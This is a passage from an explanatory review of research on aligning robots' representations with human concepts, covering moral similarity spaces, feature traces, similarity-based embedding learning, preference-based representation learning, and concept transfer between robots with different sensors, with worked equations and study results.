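Robot A applies the same principle as people in all four cases, although its positions are off by 1.75 on average. Robot B's positions are off by less than 0.4 on average, but it puts the wine on the wrong side of the boundary, so it would treat the request as the user's own business and might not check the medicine. Robot A is therefore better aligned if we count matching principles, but not if we compare positions.

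Suppose the designer now adds the principle of beneficence, from medical ethics, with a prototype at 5. The boundaries move to 2.5 and 7.5, and people place both the wine and the third coffee under the new principle. Robot B now agrees with people in all four cases and Robot A in only two. Checking whether a robot assigns the same principles as people is therefore a good measure of alignment while the list of principles stays the same, but where the robot positions the cases also matters if the list may change.

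Like the robotics score, the result depends on which cases are tested. With the original two principles, Robot B agrees with people in 75% of cases. Adding six more easy requests would raise that to 90% without making the robot any safer with wine.

### A test with engineering students

Verheyen and Peterson tested whether people's judgments produce such regions. In a compulsory engineering ethics course at Texas A&M, 475 students completed an online survey. The researchers excluded 83 who had failed an attention check, had not understood the instructions or admitted to making too little effort.

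The remaining 392 students read ten cases, two for each principle. They rated how similar the cases in each of the 45 pairs were "from a moral point of view" on a scale from 1 to 7, and chose which principle should apply to each case, with "none" as an option. They were told to ignore accidental factual, physical or historical similarities, but were not told in what moral respect to compare the cases. Some students (173) chose the principles first, while the other 219 rated the similarities first, before seeing the principles.

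The next table gives the share of students who chose the intended principle. The two figures in each range come from the two versions of the survey.

| Principle | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit | Car safety improvements: 58–68% | Reducing CO₂ emissions: 46–55% |
| Precautionary | Challenger disaster: 82–86% | A suspected carcinogen: 79–86% |
| Sustainability | Water project in Florida: 75–76% | Biofuels: 73–76% |
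| Autonomy | Internet censorship in China: 81–83% | Texas law against local fracking bans: 69–78% |
| Fairness | Rural broadband: 65–66% | Rocket launch site near a village: 59–62% |

The intended principle was the most popular choice for every case. But only 9% of students chose it for all ten.

The researchers then averaged the similarity ratings and used multidimensional scaling to turn them into a map. The two cases for each principle lay close together, even for students who had not yet seen the principles. Three dimensions were enough to separate all five principles. In two dimensions, the autonomy and fairness cases overlapped. Students also often applied one of these two principles to the other's cases.

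The map fitted the students' averages only moderately well. Stress, the measure of misfit, was 0.088 in three dimensions, just below the researchers' threshold of 0.092 for ruling out chance. Random numbers gave 0.140 on average. Ten points in three dimensions have 30 coordinates, which gives a program a lot of freedom to fit 45 averages. Still, the map reflects some real structure, because when the researchers shuffled the students' averages among the pairs, fewer than one shuffle in a thousand fitted as well as the real data.

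Part of that structure may come from the wording of the cases. In the published summary of the fracking case, property owners object to losing their "independence, self-governance and freedom", the three things the autonomy principle protects. The censorship case also mentions limits on freedom, so students might have matched the two cases by vocabulary. This explanation works less well for the Challenger disaster and the suspected carcinogen. Both cases involve an unproven danger, but their descriptions share few words.

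### Borders between principles

The map is least reliable for distances between cases that fall under different principles. When Verheyen and Peterson kept only one case per principle, most of the 32 possible combinations failed the shuffling test. They conclude that the structure is "mostly local" and comes mainly from the high similarity between the two cases for each principle. The test was unlikely to find anything else, because five cases have only ten distances, and a program can fit ten distances fairly well in almost any order. But the full map also fitted small differences better than large ones. This is a problem for the method because the hardest new cases are likely to lie far from any prototype, where the border depends on the larger distances.

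If a principle has two prototypes and covers every case nearest to either one, its region consists of two cells, which together need not be convex. For example, on a line with precaution prototypes at 0 and 10 and an autonomy prototype at 5, precaution applies below 2.5 and above 7.5 but not in between. The students' two prototypes for each principle lay close together, so this may matter little for their map.

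Verheyen and Peterson also suggest using the extra prototypes to measure the degree to which each principle applies to a case. Choosing one prototype per principle in every possible combination gives 32 maps, each with sharp borders. If a case falls under the cost-benefit principle on 20 maps and the precautionary principle on 12, the principles apply to it to degrees of about 0.63 and 0.37. Verheyen and Peterson expect that the Challenger case would be split between principles in this way if its description included the cost of postponing the launch.

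This partly answers an objection based on the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that several moral duties can apply at once and that people must balance them. Verheyen and Peterson admit that their model captures only the judgments people reach after balancing their duties, not how they balance them. A robot would therefore learn that two principles apply to the wine, but not how to weigh them.

### Whether people share one moral space

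Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Gert-Jan Lokhorst, who reviewed Peterson's book, objected that judgments of moral similarity are underspecified and subjective. In a passage that Verheyen and Peterson quote, Shrader-Frechette writes that "each agent likely employs her own implicit dimension(s)". One person might compare two cases by whether they could end in catastrophe and another by whether they are fair, so averaging their similarity judgments would combine answers to different questions.

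Peterson replied to the critics in 2018 but had no new data, which the student survey was meant to provide. Researchers deliberately leave the respect of comparison open in this kind of study, because a question about fairness could not have shown whether students use fairness on their own.

On subjectivity, Verheyen and Peterson point out that the averages were very stable, with a reliability of 0.99. Individual students, however, agreed rather little. The average correlation between two students' ratings was 0.29 in one version of the survey and 0.23 in the other. A standard formula for the reliability of an average shows how both can be true. For n people whose ratings have an average correlation of r,

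reliability = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With 173 people and a correlation of 0.29, the formula gives a reliability of 0.99, regardless of why the correlation is low. Suppose half the students had judged by catastrophe and the other half by fairness, with a correlation of 0.58 within each half and none between them. The average correlation would still be about 0.29 and the students' average judgments would be just as stable, so the high reliability does not answer Shrader-Frechette's objection.

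The individual-differences analysis by Verheyen and Peterson gives better evidence on whether people use the same dimensions. It used INDSCAL, which gives each person a weight for each dimension of a common space. A student who judged only by fairness should have weights near zero on dimensions unrelated to it, but the lowest weight in three dimensions was 0.76. This is evidence against everyone using entirely different dimensions. It is weaker evidence that everyone uses the same ones, because INDSCAL can represent differences between people only as different weights on shared dimensions. Students who chose unintended principles more often also fitted the common space less well, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.35, so some of the disagreement seems to be systematic.

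Because people disagree, building a moral map also requires ratings from many of them. When the researchers averaged the ratings of only 20 students, the three-dimensional map failed at least one of their two statistical tests in 50% of samples from one version of the survey and 37% from the other. With 80 students, the failure rates fell to 14% and 1%. A robot could not build a stable map from one such survey of a household of four, and a map based on hundreds of students might not fit anyone in the household well.

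### Similar cases and right answers

People could agree perfectly on how similar cases are and still disagree about what is right. Suppose one person thinks that the shuttle engineer's superiors were wrong to ignore the unproven warning and that regulators should have banned the suspected carcinogen early, while another thinks the opposite about both. They may still find the two cases very similar, and both may say that the precautionary principle should be used to decide them, because they disagree only about which precautions were reasonable. The survey could not have detected this disagreement, because neither task had participants judge whether the action in a case was right.

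The geometry has the same limitation, because distances show how different two cases are but not which is better. A robot could reproduce every distance in a person's moral space and still consistently choose what that person considers wrong.

Shared concepts may still be necessary. Rane and colleagues argue that people's concepts shape their values and limit what they can value. If a robot has no concept of someone's independence, it can hardly learn how much its user values that independence. To reach a moral conclusion about a new case, Verheyen and Peterson combine survey data with the assumption that people's similarity judgments are reasonably accurate on average. That assumption could fail for a whole population, since a majority can overlook a moral difference.

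Even without the assumption, the map can show when someone treats two cases differently despite judging them similar. A robot could check its own decisions the same way and ask its user about any similar cases it treats differently.

### Dimensions that no sensor measures

Prototypes, distances and regions can model both moral principles and careful carrying. The robot can find the position of a new carry by computing tilt and speed from its sensors. But the three dimensions of the students' map came from their ratings, and no instrument measures them. To place an eleventh case on the map, the researchers would have to ask people how similar it is to the other ten.

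A robot cannot stop to run a survey, so it would have to estimate the position from what it observes. Two carries with the same tilt and speed may pass 30 centimetres from a chair that is empty in one case and holds a small child in the other. Their measured movements are almost identical, but they are far apart morally because the child could get burned. A robot that represents both as "obstacle at 30 centimetres" loses the information it needs to distinguish them, and no choice of moral prototypes can restore it.

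## How human feedback corrects a robot's representation

A robot that represents an empty chair and a small child as the same obstacle lacks a dimension that distinguishes them, and the people around it are well placed to supply one. Between 2018 and 2024, roboticists developed several kinds of feedback for this purpose and tested them mostly on single robot arms, with a few features they had chosen in advance. These experiments are therefore much simpler than the tasks of current vision-language-action models. Each method can be read as an operation on a conceptual space, as in the table, although the papers do not present them that way.

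| What the person does | What happens to the robot's space |
|---|---|
| Pushes the arm in a way that no known feature explains | The robot loses trust in its set of dimensions |
| Guides the arm from above the laptop to a comfortable distance | The space gains a dimension |
| Picks the two most similar of three carries | Distances between carries change |
| Ranks videos of carries by preference | Distances change to reflect how much the person likes each carry |
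| Says in words what matters | Some dimensions drop out, or the axes get names |

### Noticing that a dimension is missing

Suppose a robot's representation includes only how far its arm travels and how high the mug is above the table. The robot can choose among three routes. Route A is short but high, with a penalty of 0 for travel and 1 for height. Route B is long but low, with penalties of 1 and 0. Route C is long and high, with penalties of 1 and 1. The user always picks C because only C avoids the laptop. Giving travel or height more weight cannot explain this choice, since C's total penalty is never lower than A's or B's.

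Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, turned this kind of failure into a measure of the robot's confidence. They assume that a person chooses route x with probability

P(x | θ, β) = exp(−β θ·Φ(x)) / Σ exp(−β θ·Φ(x′)).

Φ(x) lists the route's features, θ holds their weights, and the sum runs over all available routes. The number β measures how consistently the user picks routes with a low weighted total of features. At β = 0 the choice is random, so C has a probability of one third. If all the weight is on travel, the probability of C falls to 0.21 at β = 1 and 0.05 at β = 3. No weighting raises it above one third, so the robot's best explanation is that the user chooses at random.

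Robots usually treat β as fixed. Here the robot estimates β and θ together, and a low β for every θ suggests that its features cannot account for what the person is doing. The weights in θ apply to costs, not distances, but the same conclusion holds for a conceptual space. If no weights fit a person's choices, the space may lack a dimension.

Twelve people tested the method by guiding a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf down to a table, past a laptop. The robot's representation had three features: the efficiency of the movement and the cup's distances from the table and the laptop. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right weighting of these features. When the researchers asked them to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a feature missing from the representation,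 the robot's confidence was low for every weighting.

The method failed when the person started from a different position. Some people who were protecting their clothes also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. This is the same kind of error as relying on the blue desk mat, because the robot used a correlated feature it could already represent in place of the one that mattered.

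In another case, the robot had the right feature but was still unsure. Its formula added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole path, so the ideal movement was to lower the cup straight to the table and keep it there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so the robot classified a single demonstration as careless, though it inferred the right answer from all 12 together.

### Learning less from a push

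A robot has less time to think when someone pushes its arm in the middle of a task. For this case, which a conference paper by the same group had introduced in 2018, Bobu and colleagues use a quicker estimate:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)).

Here u is the person's push, and u\* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. The constant k is the number of dimensions a push can have, and λ sets how much effort counts. Suppose the robot knows only the mug's height, and the person pushes the arm 1 unit down and 3 units sideways, away from the laptop. Pushing 1 unit straight down would have lowered the mug just as much, so the difference in squared effort is 10 − 1 = 9. If the person had pushed 1 unit down but only 0.3 units sideways, the difference would be 0.09 and the confidence 100 times higher.

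The robot then estimates how likely a known feature is to explain the push, and adjusts its weights less when this is unlikely. In the example, it would mostly ignore the push instead of inferring that the user wants the mug lower.

In a study with 12 participants, the robot behaved significantly better with this method than with the standard one when people corrected something it did not represent, and about as well when they corrected something it did represent. Participants also reported less unintended learning, but they did not find that the robot completed the task more as they wanted. This is unsurprising, because the method stops the robot from learning the wrong thing but does not enable it to represent what people were trying to correct.

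### Why a gap looks like human error

A low β can also come from a careless user, or from one who chooses carefully but in a way the probability formula does not describe. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish the second case from a missing feature.

A user who picks C every time is probably not choosing at random. The estimate of β does not capture this consistency, because its lowest value means "random". A robot could look for patterns in the choices it cannot explain, which may point to a missing dimension. But people also make consistent mistakes, for example because the arm is harder to push in one direction, so a pattern does not prove that a dimension is missing.

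Giving the robot a richer representation does not remove the problem and may make it harder to notice. A network that reads whole camera images can nearly always find something that fits a few demonstrations. Bobu and Peng call this feature confusion, and see more, and more varied, human input as the only solution. Enough varied input eventually rules out every wrong explanation, even though each piece might fit some of them. A robot that has to react to a push within a second cannot wait for that much input.

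Another approach trains several identical networks and treats differences in their outputs as a warning. This is good for spotting unfamiliar situations, but if every network receives only tilt and speed, their outputs may match and still be wrong about the laptop. In their 2024 review, Bobu and colleagues still list fast detection during a task as an open problem.

When a robot detects a possible gap in its representation, it can discard the person's input, learn from it cautiously, or stop and ask, which is the only one of the three that can fill the gap.

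### Adding a dimension with feature traces

More demonstrations are an inefficient way to teach a robot a feature it is missing. A demonstration of how to carry a mug well combines everything the person cares about, and it rarely includes bad positions, such as the mug right above the keyboard. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) asked people to teach the missing feature on its own. The person places the gripper where the feature is strongest and guides it to where the feature is absent, along a path called a feature trace. The feature's value falls along the whole path. To teach closeness to a laptop, for example, a user starts directly above it and moves the arm away until the distance feels comfortable.

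A neural network φ learns the feature from the order of the states along the trace. For a state s that comes before a state s′, training raises the probability

P(s > s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))),

which is the Bradley-Terry model again, applied to positions of the arm instead of whole movements. Training also makes the starting points of different traces hard to tell apart by their value, and likewise the end points. Otherwise each trace could have its own scale.

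A trace of 39 states, the average length in the experiments, yields 741 comparisons, one for each ordered pair of states. By moving the arm only ten times, a person can record ten such traces, which yield 7,410 ordered pairs, plus 90 pairs of matching starts and ends.

The robot adds the new feature with a weight of zero and then goes back to the push it could not explain. In conceptual-space terms, it gains a dimension that at first makes no difference to any distance. It then updates the feature's weight in the cost function by

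θ′ = θ − α(Φ(corrected path) − Φ(planned path)),

where α is the step size. If closeness to the laptop adds up to 8 along the planned path and 3 along the corrected one, a step size of 0.1 raises the cost of closeness from 0 to 0.5. The robot replans and moves further from the laptop.

The researchers tested six features on a physical arm, including the cup's tilt, distance from the table and closeness to a laptop. They compared the learned features with the true ones at 10,000 positions, many far from any trace. Most of the learned features matched the true ones well, but the robot learned only the general shape of the hardest one, which penalised hitting two objects and, less strongly, passing between them.

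They then compared the method with one that learns a whole reward function from demonstrations. For every number of traces or demonstrations up to ten, the rewards built on traced features were closer to the true reward, even though the demonstrations contained more states. The rewards built on traced features also produced better movements when used for planning.

Twelve people without experience of the method later taught three features in a simulator, because the pandemic ruled out work with the real arm. Their features were much better than untrained ones and not significantly worse than an expert's. However, all twelve people had a technical background, and the researchers had told them which feature to teach. The study therefore does not show that someone who feels uneasy about how the robot carries something can work out which feature is causing the unease.

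### What a trace leaves out

The drop in alignment error to a third, which Bobu and colleagues report in their review, came when an expert taught features by trace on the real robot. Features taught in the simulator or by inexperienced teachers were noisier and lost much of this advantage. The review says in one place that noisy features are about as badly aligned as raw observations, and in another only that their alignment is closer to that of raw observations. Either way, adding a dimension helps only if the robot learns it well.

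The network also needs suitable input. Bobu and colleagues found it surprisingly hard to train on positions and orientations together, because the two correlated in misleading ways. They used only positions for some features and only orientations for others, so someone had to know in advance which kind each feature depended on. If the robot's sensor readings are the same whether a child or a bag is on the chair, no trace can teach it the difference.

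Traces have another limitation as measurements of a conceptual space, which the papers do not discuss. They record that the laptop's closeness falls along the path, but not how large each step seems to the user. Moving from 5 to 10 centimetres away may bring great relief, while moving from 25 to 30 may make no difference. The trace shows only a fall in both cases, and the values between the two ends depend partly on how the network fits the data. The robot can therefore learn the right dimension but space the values along it differently from the user.

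*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, the journal version, relaxes one assumption by letting a person state that a trace begins or ends partway along the feature's range, for example at 50%. This helps when no path leads steadily from the feature's highest value to its lowest, but the robot still gets numbers only for the two ends of the trace. Some features remain hard to trace. Slowing down near objects, for example, depends on both speed and position, and a person who wants a "comfortable" carry may not know where to start.

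### Reshaping distances with similarity judgments

SIRL (Similarity-based Implicit Representation Learning) avoids the need to name or trace anything. The person sees three robot movements and picks the two that are most alike. If P₁ and P₂ are the chosen pair and N is the third movement, the network adjusts its embedding to reduce

max(d(P₁, P₂) − d(P₁, N) + α, 0) + max(d(P₁, P₂) − d(P₂, N) + α, 0),

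where d is the squared distance in the embedding and α is a margin. Suppose the chosen pair has a squared distance of 4, while N is at 3 from P₁ and 5 from P₂. With a margin of 1, the two terms are 2 and 0. The network has to pull the pair together or push N away from P₁. If it brings the pair's squared distance down to 1 and leaves the others alone, both terms are zero.

Of all the methods here, this one comes closest to measuring a conceptual space for a task. It uses the same kind of question as the odd-one-out studies of everyday objects, but the items are movements. People judge which movements are similar rather than which they prefer. This matters because the same person can want different things on different days. In an example by Bobu and colleagues, a user normally wants the mug kept away from the laptop, but wants a small espresso close to it so that the rest of the table stays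 clear. The reward changes, but it still depends on the same dimension, distance from the laptop. A robot that has learned this dimension needs to learn only a new weight.

In the simulated tabletop environment, with 2,037 numbers per movement, an embedding trained on 100 similarity answers was useless for predicting preferences. With 1,000 answers, it did better than every alternative, including networks trained on the same number of preference questions. Those networks often predicted later preferences less well than a network with random, untrained values, presumably because they had picked up features that correlated with their training preferences but did not matter in general.

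In the study with ten real users, participants had trouble with the display. They saw three-dimensional movements on a flat screen, and some judged similarity differently from different viewpoints.

Some participants struggled to answer when both features changed at once. For example, one carry may match a second in height and a third in distance from the laptop. Bobu and colleagues worry that people then fall back on their preferences, so the answers are no longer neutral. But these questions are the most informative for measuring a conceptual space, because only they show how much a difference in height counts against a difference in distance. The better remedy may be to state the purpose of the comparison and keep it fixed, so that the weight people give each feature stays fixed too.

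### How SIRL falls short of a measured space

A SIRL embedding is not a full conceptual space. Rotating the whole space does not change its distances, so no coordinate needs to stand for height or tilt. Bobu and colleagues therefore tested the embedding by fitting a linear map from it to the true features. In the user study, the embedding did slightly better for people whose preferences involved both features than for the others, which hints that it had mixed the two features.

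The sizes of the distances are also uncertain. Once N is far enough from the chosen pair, the answer stops affecting the embedding, whether the person found N slightly odd or completely different. Many overlapping triplets would narrow down the distances, as they do in multidimensional scaling, but the engineer chooses the size of the margin rather than measuring it from people's judgments.

Finally, the study pooled the answers of all ten participants into one embedding. The embedding worked about as well for a person whose similarity answers the researchers had left out, which is consistent with people sharing a space. But all ten had just heard the same description of the same two features. Bobu and colleagues suggest repeating the study with people who already live with a robot and have their own ideas about what it should do. This could also test whether a shared embedding hides differences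 between users.

### When preferences stand in for similarity

Describing movements by joint positions is convenient for research, but most current robot policies work from camera images. *What Matters to You?* uses feedback to retrain an image network to try to make it attend to what the user cares about, a method it calls Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL). The user ranks three videos. If the user likes video i best, then j, then k, training places i closer to j than to k in the network's representation.

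To compute the distance between two videos, the program pairs their frames so that the average distance between paired frames is as small as possible, a technique called optimal transport. Suppose the embedding has one dimension, one video's two frames lie at 0 and 4, and the other's lie at 1 and 5. The best match pairs 0 with 1 and 4 with 5, so the distance between the videos is 1. The robot gets a higher reward the closer its own frames are to those of a video the user likes. As the paper defines it, the matching ignores the order of frames, so a video and its reverse are at distance zero. This could matter for a task such as serving coffee, where the order of the steps is important.

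The experiments in that paper used a simulated user with a known reward. In one task, a robot arm had to push two objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. After RAPL training with 150 rankings, the arm succeeded about 70% of the time, roughly as often as a robot trained on the true reward. The alternatives, including standard preference learning and several ready-made image networks, rarely got above 10%. With only 25 rankings, RAPL reached about 45%.

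Two further tests help show whether the learned representation relies on shortcuts. In a cluttered scene where the objects' shape mattered but their colour did not, the robot succeeded about 65% of the time. A representation trained on videos of one make of robot arm also worked for another make, so it cannot have depended much on the arm's appearance. Images of which parts of the scene influenced each network showed that standard preference learning drew on irrelevant parts, while RAPL focused on the objects and the goal.

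However, these results concern the representation used to compute the reward, not the policy's own. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers gave every policy the true positions of the objects and used images only to compute the reward. The robot learned to act well because its reward came from a well-aligned representation, but the researchers did not test whether the robot would have represented the scene correctly by itself.

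### What real rankings added, and what they cannot

Tian and colleagues confirmed their main result outside simulation, in experiments with physical robots and real human rankings. They wanted to limit how much feedback they needed because collecting 200 rankings for one task took them about a day. They adjusted existing policies that take camera images as input, which is closer to how engineers train robots now than using a list of hand-chosen features.

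Yet rankings contain much less information about a person's space than similarity judgments do. Every video can be placed on a single line according to how much the user likes it. If the user prefers i to j and j to k, then i is closer to j than to k on that line. One dimension, "how good is this carry?", therefore satisfies every ranking, whatever the user pays attention to. In practice, the image network starts with many other dimensions, and training does not remove them all.

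A space with little more than that one dimension is efficient as long as the user wants the same thing. When the mug contains an espresso and the user wants it near the laptop, a robot with separate dimensions can change one weight, while a robot whose space has collapsed towards "good" and "bad" may need a new set of rankings. The choice between the methods depends on whether the engineer wants a robot that quickly learns to do one task well or a representation that several tasks and users can share.

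### Naming dimensions in words

A user can also tell the robot what matters. This can be very effective where psychologists have already worked out the dimensions, as they have for emotion but not for careful carrying. Bobu and Peng describe a system that places emotion words such as "happy" and "sad" in a space with three dimensions from social psychology: valence (how pleasant an emotion is), arousal and dominance. The designer supplies the dimensions, so people only have to teach the robot what belongs where. Feedback about one emotion helps with all the others, and the robot can handle a new emotion that lies between two it knows. This is very much how Gärdenfors expects a conceptual space to help with learning.

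Engineers can use a concept bottleneck to build named axes into a network. The network first estimates a short list of named quantities, such as tilt, speed and laptop distance, then computes an action from those estimates alone. An engineer can read the list and correct a wrong value before the arm moves. The bottleneck also fixes the axes, which similarity judgments do not determine.

The bottleneck has two weaknesses. First, a quantity that nobody put on the list cannot influence the action until someone adds it. Second, if training rewards good actions more than accurate estimates, the number labelled "tilt" can come to carry information about the blue mat as well. To check for this, the engineer would have to move the mat and see whether the estimated tilt stays the same.

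Language models can select the relevant dimensions without asking the user to list them. Masked IRL, the 2025 method that takes "Stay away from the laptop" as an example, uses a language model to infer from an instruction which parts of the robot's state are relevant, then trains the reward function to ignore changes in the rest. In a conceptual space, such a mask gives the irrelevant dimensions a weight of zero, so two carrying motions that differ only in where the mat lies end up at the same point. The user does not need to have noticed the mat, because the language model can infer that such an instruction is rarely about a mat.

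This kind of selection addresses a problem that Bobu and Peng raised in 2022. A representation that serves many tasks will always contain some features that are irrelevant to a given task, and these can mislead the robot if they correlate with the relevant ones. They suggested, among other things, an interface in which the person points out the features that matter for the task. A language model can produce an initial selection.

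The language model can also make the more dangerous mistake of dropping a dimension that matters. "Bring me my coffee, quickly" does not mention the laptop, so the model might drop laptop distance, which the robot needs to avoid spilling coffee on the keyboard. A mask also cannot add anything that the robot's state does not contain, and instructions seldom specify a scale. "Not too close" names a dimension, but the robot still has to learn from a trace or a few comparisons whether that means 10 centimetres or 40.

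Vision-language-action models already accept instructions, and researchers can now also correct them from inside the network. The models contain directions for concepts such as speed, and strengthening one changes the robot's behaviour without retraining. In effect, this adjusts the weight of an existing dimension. It is faster than collecting a thousand similarity judgments, but someone first has to find the direction and show that it represents in the policy what its label means to the user. If the network has no direction for the distance between mug and laptop, a person still has to teach it one.

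## When robot and human do not share dimensions

A robot can learn a new dimension from a teacher only if its sensors respond to that dimension and the teacher knows about it. The colour-matching study showed that people differ in what they perceive, but a robot with a laser scanner and no sense of smell differs from all of them. Even if a robot and a person share a dimension such as brightness, a camera and an eye measure it differently.

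### The same colours through two cameras

This problem is easier to study with pairs of robots, because researchers can inspect both representations directly. In a doctoral dissertation at Georgia Tech, *Communication and Alignment of Grounded Symbolic Knowledge Among Heterogeneous Robots*, Kira (2010) built conceptual spaces into real robots and tried to pass knowledge from one robot to another.

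Two robots of the same wheeled model drove around a laboratory, one with a cheap web camera and the other with a camcorder. Kira chose 225 images of brown, black, blue, grey and white objects, 150 for training and 75 for testing. Each robot learned a region for each colour in a space with red, green and blue axes. Kira then had each robot classify its own test images using the other's regions.

| Robot | Correct with its own regions | Correct with the other's regions |
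|---|---|---|
| Web camera | 80.8% | 19.2% |
| Camcorder | 79.7% | 21.9% |

Guessing would give 20%. The camcorder recorded duller, darker colours, so the same objects produced regions in different places. Kira concludes that robots with different sensors cannot simply copy each other's properties.

A fall to chance is suspicious, though, because even a dull camera should record white objects as lighter than black ones. Kira numbered the colours differently on the two robots, and only brown had the same number on both. If the scoring compared these numbers without translating them, even regions that transferred perfectly would have scored about 20%. Kira does not mention translating them when describing the test.

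Another of Kira's experiments provides more reliable evidence. Three robots with different cameras learned to recognise twelve objects from image features designed to be repeatable. One robot recognised most of the objects more than 90% of the time with its own models. When it used another robot's models, its average recognition rate was lower, and its rate for two objects fell below 70%. A difference in cameras therefore makes recognition noticeably worse, but more so for some objects than others, so an engineer who tested only a few objects could miss the problem.

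The same could happen if an engineer copied a person's colour regions into a robot's camera coordinates, which depend on the camera's lens, sensor and settings.

### Matching regions by looking at the same thing

Kira's remedy avoids comparing coordinates. Both robots look at the same object, and each calculates how strongly the object belongs to each of its own properties, on a scale from 0 to 1. For property j on robot A and property k on robot B, the strength of the match is

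PC(j, k) = average of min(s_A(j), s_B(k)) / s_A(j).

Here s_A(j) and s_B(k) are an object's degrees of membership in the two properties, and the average covers the objects for which j is robot A's strongest property. Suppose grey is property 4 on robot A and property 2 on robot B. An object with memberships of 0.86 and 0.75 contributes 0.75/0.86, or 0.87, to the average for this pair. Robot A matches each of its properties to the robot B property with the highest average.

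Kira calls the table of these averages a confusion matrix. Some entries are misleadingly high because a light grey object also counts partly as white. To reduce this effect, Kira computes a second table from robot B's side and multiplies the corresponding entries, so that a match has to be strong in both directions.

The two robots with different cameras matched all five colours and three textures correctly, although one now described colours by red, green and blue and the other by hue, saturation and brightness. In a harder test with 34 objects, another pair of robots matched eight of ten properties. The errors involved textures, which varied together across the objects. In both tests, Kira had paired the images by hand. When Kira instead steered the second pair of robots to look at the same objects, they matched only five of the ten properties correctly after 64 views.

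The robots could then exchange whole concepts. Kira represents an object as a table of how strongly its properties occur together, such as red with smooth. Before sending a table, a robot zeroes every entry that involves an unshared property. For example, one robot measured size and shape with a laser scanner, so it zeroed the entries involving those properties when sending a concept to a robot without a scanner. The receiving robot then replaces the sender's property numbers with its own.

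The two receiving robots had average recognition rates of 72% and 77% before seeing any training examples themselves. Robots that learned alone reached only 49% and 46% after one example of each object. After all the training examples, the robots that had benefited from transfer were ahead by less than one percentage point.

Transferring knowledge based on raw camera values was riskier. In a related experiment with a standard classifier and different colour scales, it made one robot's recognition over the whole training period more than a third worse than learning alone, whereas transfer through intermediate properties helped that robot. The other robot benefited from both kinds of transfer, so the properties were needed to prevent harm in only one direction.

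### Measuring what gets lost

Matched regions seldom coincide exactly. Kira measures the mismatch with the variation of information:

VI = H(G) + H(G′) − 2I(G, G′).

G is whether an object falls in robot A's region, and G′ is whether it falls in robot B's. H is the uncertainty about each answer, measured in bits, and I is how much knowing one answer reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose the robots each classify half of all carries of the mug as "near the laptop", so that each H is 1. If they always agree, I is also 1 and VI is 0. If they agree on 90% of the carries, with disagreements split evenly between the two directions, VI is 0.94. If their answers are unrelated, VI is 2.

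To test the measure, Kira trained one robot to treat certain pairs of colours as a single property. As the number of merged pairs rose from zero to three, the average VI rose from 0.72 to 0.85, and the receiving robot's recognition rate fell from 82% to 69%. Across all eight combinations of merged and separate pairs, VI and the recognition rate correlated at −0.84. VI is therefore useful for comparing possible partners, but a single value is hard to interpret because VI was 0.72 even without any merging.

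The sending robot could also estimate how well the receiver would recognise objects by testing itself with only the properties they shared. This predicted the receiver's average recognition rate to within about 7 percentage points. For individual objects, the estimate was wrong by 21 points on average, so the sender could not tell which ones the receiver would fail to recognise.

### Robots with no sensors in common

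Kira's robots all had cameras. *A Conceptual Space Architecture for Widely Heterogeneous Robotic Systems*, by Jung, Menon and Arkin, extends the approach to robots that share no sensors. In its scenario, a team searches for a biological or chemical hazard. A small flying robot carries radar, a camera and a thermal camera, and a crawling robot carries a chemical analyser and an airflow sensor.

Each robot has an "abstract sensor layer", software that turns raw readings into features such as temperature, shape or chemical composition. These features are positions in the domains of a conceptual space. The robots exchange the concepts they recognise, along with a time and a location, instead of sensor readings. Chemical composition has a high weight in the concept of the hazard because a harmless rubbish bin may have the same colour and shape as the hazard.

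This is a plausible way to combine partial knowledge. The flying robot can find a suspicious barrel, and the crawling robot can check its contents. But neither robot gains the other's dimension, so the flying robot cannot verify a report about chemistry. The design was still being implemented and tested when the paper was written, so the paper does not show how well the exchange works.

### From recognising objects to controlling an arm

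Kira suggests that robots might exchange policies once they can match what they perceive, but leaves this for future work. Some of the method would also work for a person and a robot with a learned policy. They could watch the same carries, and the person could rate how well "close to the laptop" or "level" describes each one. For each description, an engineer could train a small classifier on the policy's embedding and compare its output with the person's ratings. The person and the robot would not need to measure closeness on the same scale.

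Other parts of Kira's method would not carry over to a policy network. Kira trained both robots on the same list of colours, so each colour had a correct match. A policy network learns no such list, and what a person calls "level" may have no counterpart in it. Setting an unshared property to zero is safe in Kira's tables because a zero removes the property from the calculation. But if a policy takes the mug's distance from the laptop as an input, zero would mean that the mug is touching the laptop, so the engineer would have to retrain the policy to work without that input.

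A policy's errors also affect its later decisions, whereas mistaking an object in one photograph does not affect how a robot classifies the next. If a policy misjudges a distance, the arm moves to the wrong place and the next decision starts from there. Good recognition rates for transferred concepts are therefore weak evidence that a transferred policy would be safe.

### What no recovery map can restore

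Matching regions cannot help if the robot's sensors do not respond to a dimension. Suppose a robot has a camera and a force sensor but no thermometer. It carries two identical mugs with lids, one full of hot coffee and the other of lukewarm coffee. The user knows which is which, but the robot's observations are the same for both, and so is anything it computes from them.

Write h₁ and h₂ for the user's values for the two mugs, and m for the robot's single estimate. Whatever m is,

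(m − h₁)² + (m − h₂)² ≥ ½(h₁ − h₂)².

The error is smallest when m is halfway between the two values. If the user places the mugs at 0.2 and 0.9 on a scale of warmth, the total squared error is at least 0.245. The same limit applies to a nonlinear recovery map, a larger network, or a network trained on more demonstrations.

In the formal account by Bobu and colleagues, unprocessed observations can capture everything in the person's representation only if they contain enough information. The account also gives the robot a history of observations instead of a single one, which sometimes supplies the missing information. A camera beside an opaque mug cannot show how full it is, but the force sensor can measure its weight once the arm lifts it. An engineer should therefore check whether some safe action would reveal a dimension before concluding that it is missing.

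A correlated cue may also be enough. Suppose 80% of the mugs the robot carries are hot and have no lid. The robot detects steam above 90% of the hot mugs and, because of glare, above 5% of the others. If it detects steam, the probability that the mug is hot is

(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05) = 0.99.

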